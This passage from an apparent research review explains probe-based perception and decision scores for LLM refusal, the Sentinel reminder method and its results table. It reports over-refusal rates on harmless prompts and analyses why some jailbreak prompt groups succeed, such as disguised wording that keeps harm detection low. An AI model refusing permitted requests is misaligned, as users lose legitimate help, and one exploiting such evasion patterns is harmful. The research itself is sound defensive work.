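To diagnose failures, Weng and colleagues gave each prompt two scores. The perception score $P$ measures how strongly attention signals harm, and the decision score $D$ measures how much the MLPs write refusal:

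$$P = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}_P|}\sum_{\ell\in\mathcal{L}_P}\frac{s_\ell-\mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}, \qquad D = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}_D|}\sum_{\ell\in\mathcal{L}_D}\text{RWS}^{M}_\ell$$

$\mathcal{L}_P$ is the set of selected attention layers, and $\mathcal{L}_D$ is the set of selected MLP layers. For attention layer $\ell$, $s_\ell$ is the harm probe's score for the prompt, and $\mu_\ell$ and $\sigma_\ell$ are the average and spread of the scores on the training prompts. $\text{RWS}^{M}_\ell$ is the refusal writing score of the MLP in layer $\ell$. For example, if two attention layers have standardised scores of 1.5 and 0.5, $P$ is 1. If two MLPs raise the refusal evidence by 3 and 1, $D$ is 2.

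In the three models shown in detail, ordinary requests that the model answered had low harm and decision scores, and plainly harmful requests that it refused had high ones. The safe XSTest prompts that the models wrongly refused had higher harm scores and higher average decision scores than those they answered. A second set of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests gave a similar result. On average, then, over-refusal seems to start with a falsely high harm signal that continues into refusal writing.

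Prompts designed to get around refusal varied in their perception and decision scores. The group that led to harmful answers most often had the lowest perception scores and fairly low decision scores, which suggests that the models missed the harm. Two other groups had higher perception scores but still weak refusal writing, which suggests that the models detected the harm but did not use that signal. A fourth group had decision scores close to those of plainly harmful requests and led to fewer harmful answers.

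The decision score is less informative than it looks, because it measures part of what determines the first word of the answer. A model that is about to comply will usually have a low score, whatever the cause. The perception score is more independent of the outcome, but a low value is ambiguous. Weng and colleagues trained the harm probes on 100 pairs of plainly worded JailbreakBench prompts, so a low score on a disguised request may mean that the model missed the harm or that the probe failed to recognise a signal that was there. The second explanation is plausible because Zhao and colleagues' Latent Guard could still detect harm in many requests that a model had answered.

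The false alarms may come from harmless wording in harmful training prompts. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) removed the words expressing harmful intent from such prompts and called the remaining wording refusal triggers. Harmless requests that the models refused had activations closer to those of the triggers than harmless requests they answered did. This fits the earlier evidence that harm probes respond to phrasing, and it suggests that the models' refusals do too.

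*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that the rate of false refusals also depended on whether the training responses contained a statement of refusal, a reason for refusing, or both. Asking the model to reason first did not solve the problem. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* found partial support for the idea that no single direction captures over-refusal across tasks, so there may be more than one kind.

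### Using the scores to choose a reminder

A reminder to be safe can make over-refusal worse, and a reminder to be helpful can make harmful answers more likely. Weng and colleagues therefore built Sentinel, which chooses a reminder for each request. Before the model starts its answer, a classifier uses the selected layers' perception and decision values to predict whether the request is harmful and whether the model will refuse it. Sentinel then adds a reminder about safety, helpfulness or both after the request, or leaves the request unchanged.

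The researchers tested Sentinel on eight chat models without written reasoning. They chose most of each model's prompts because the model had already failed on them. For each model, they collected up to 100 harmful requests it had answered and up to 100 harmless ones it had refused, along with ordinary requests it had answered normally.

| Method | Harmful answers | Over-refusals | Refusals of ordinary requests |
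|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 96% | 89% | 0.0% |
| Helpfulness reminder every time | 68% | 60% | 0.0% |
| Safety reminder every time | 30% | 85% | 2.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 27% | 93% | 1.1% |
| Sentinel, perception values only | 40% | 74% | 0.0% |
| Sentinel, decision values only | 37% | 67% | 0.3% |
| Sentinel, both | 35% | 56% | 0.1% |

With both kinds of value, Sentinel reduced harmful answers from 96% to 35% and over-refusals from 89% to 56%. It nearly matched the safety reminder on harmful requests and did slightly better than the helpfulness reminder on over-refusals.

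The first row exaggerates the improvement. A reminder to be helpful cut harmful answers from 96% to 68%, though there is no obvious reason it should make a model safer. This is probably because each model had already failed on these prompts in their original form, so almost any change to the text was more likely to remove a failure than to add one. It is fairer to compare Sentinel with the helpfulness reminder on harmful answers (68%) and with the safety reminder on over-refusals (85%). Sentinel's results are still much better than both.

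The two-stage picture explains only part of this success, most of which came from details of individual layers. Sentinel's three error rates averaged 30.3%. When the researchers reduced each kind of value to a single number, as in the formulas for $P$ and $D$, the average rose to 39.3%, almost the same as the 39.5% from giving every request the safety reminder. Combining the two numbers still worked better than using one alone in six of the eight models.

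### New prompts and larger models

Weng and colleagues tested the Sentinel classifier on requests it had not seen in training, and kept all versions of the same request in either the training set or the test set. This is good evidence that Sentinel works on new requests of familiar kinds. But the training and test prompts came from the same attack groups and benchmarks, so the experiment doesn't show that Sentinel would recognise a new kind of failure.

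Ri and colleagues trained and tested their probe on prompts from the same pool, so it has not been tested on unfamiliar benchmarks. Its results warrant caution because the probes of Tsatsos and of Jiao and Anderson did much worse on such benchmarks.

The mix of prompts also differs from ordinary use. Sentinel's main test contained 671 harmful requests that had succeeded, 694 harmless ones that the models had refused and 751 ordinary ones. Failures are much rarer among everyday requests, so if a classifier were equally accurate there, more of its alarms would be false. The researchers also left out models with too few recorded failures, such as Gemma-3-12B, which had 29 over-refusals when the minimum was 50.

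Other methods have done less well in broader tests. Ri and colleagues applied nine published safety methods to their four reasoning models, using prompts they had not selected based on each model's past failures. None of the 36 combinations reduced both harmful answers and over-refusals. Sentinel has not had a comparable test.

There is little evidence from larger models. Sentinel's largest model has 31 billion parameters, and Ri and colleagues' largest has 32 billion. Frank ran patching experiments on models of up to 72 billion parameters, but looked for individual heads and did not diagnose failures. Hauke and colleagues also tested Llama-3.3-70B, but only on detecting instructions hidden in medical documents. DeepSeek-R1 is far larger, but the evidence from it covers only its behaviour, not its activations.

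Outside researchers usually can't run these tests on closed models because they have no access to the activations. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* lists this as a limitation of its method. Hauke and colleagues note that a verbaliser of the kind they used has already helped audit safety-relevant behaviour in a frontier model before its release, but they don't describe any test in that audit of how a harm signal leads to refusal.
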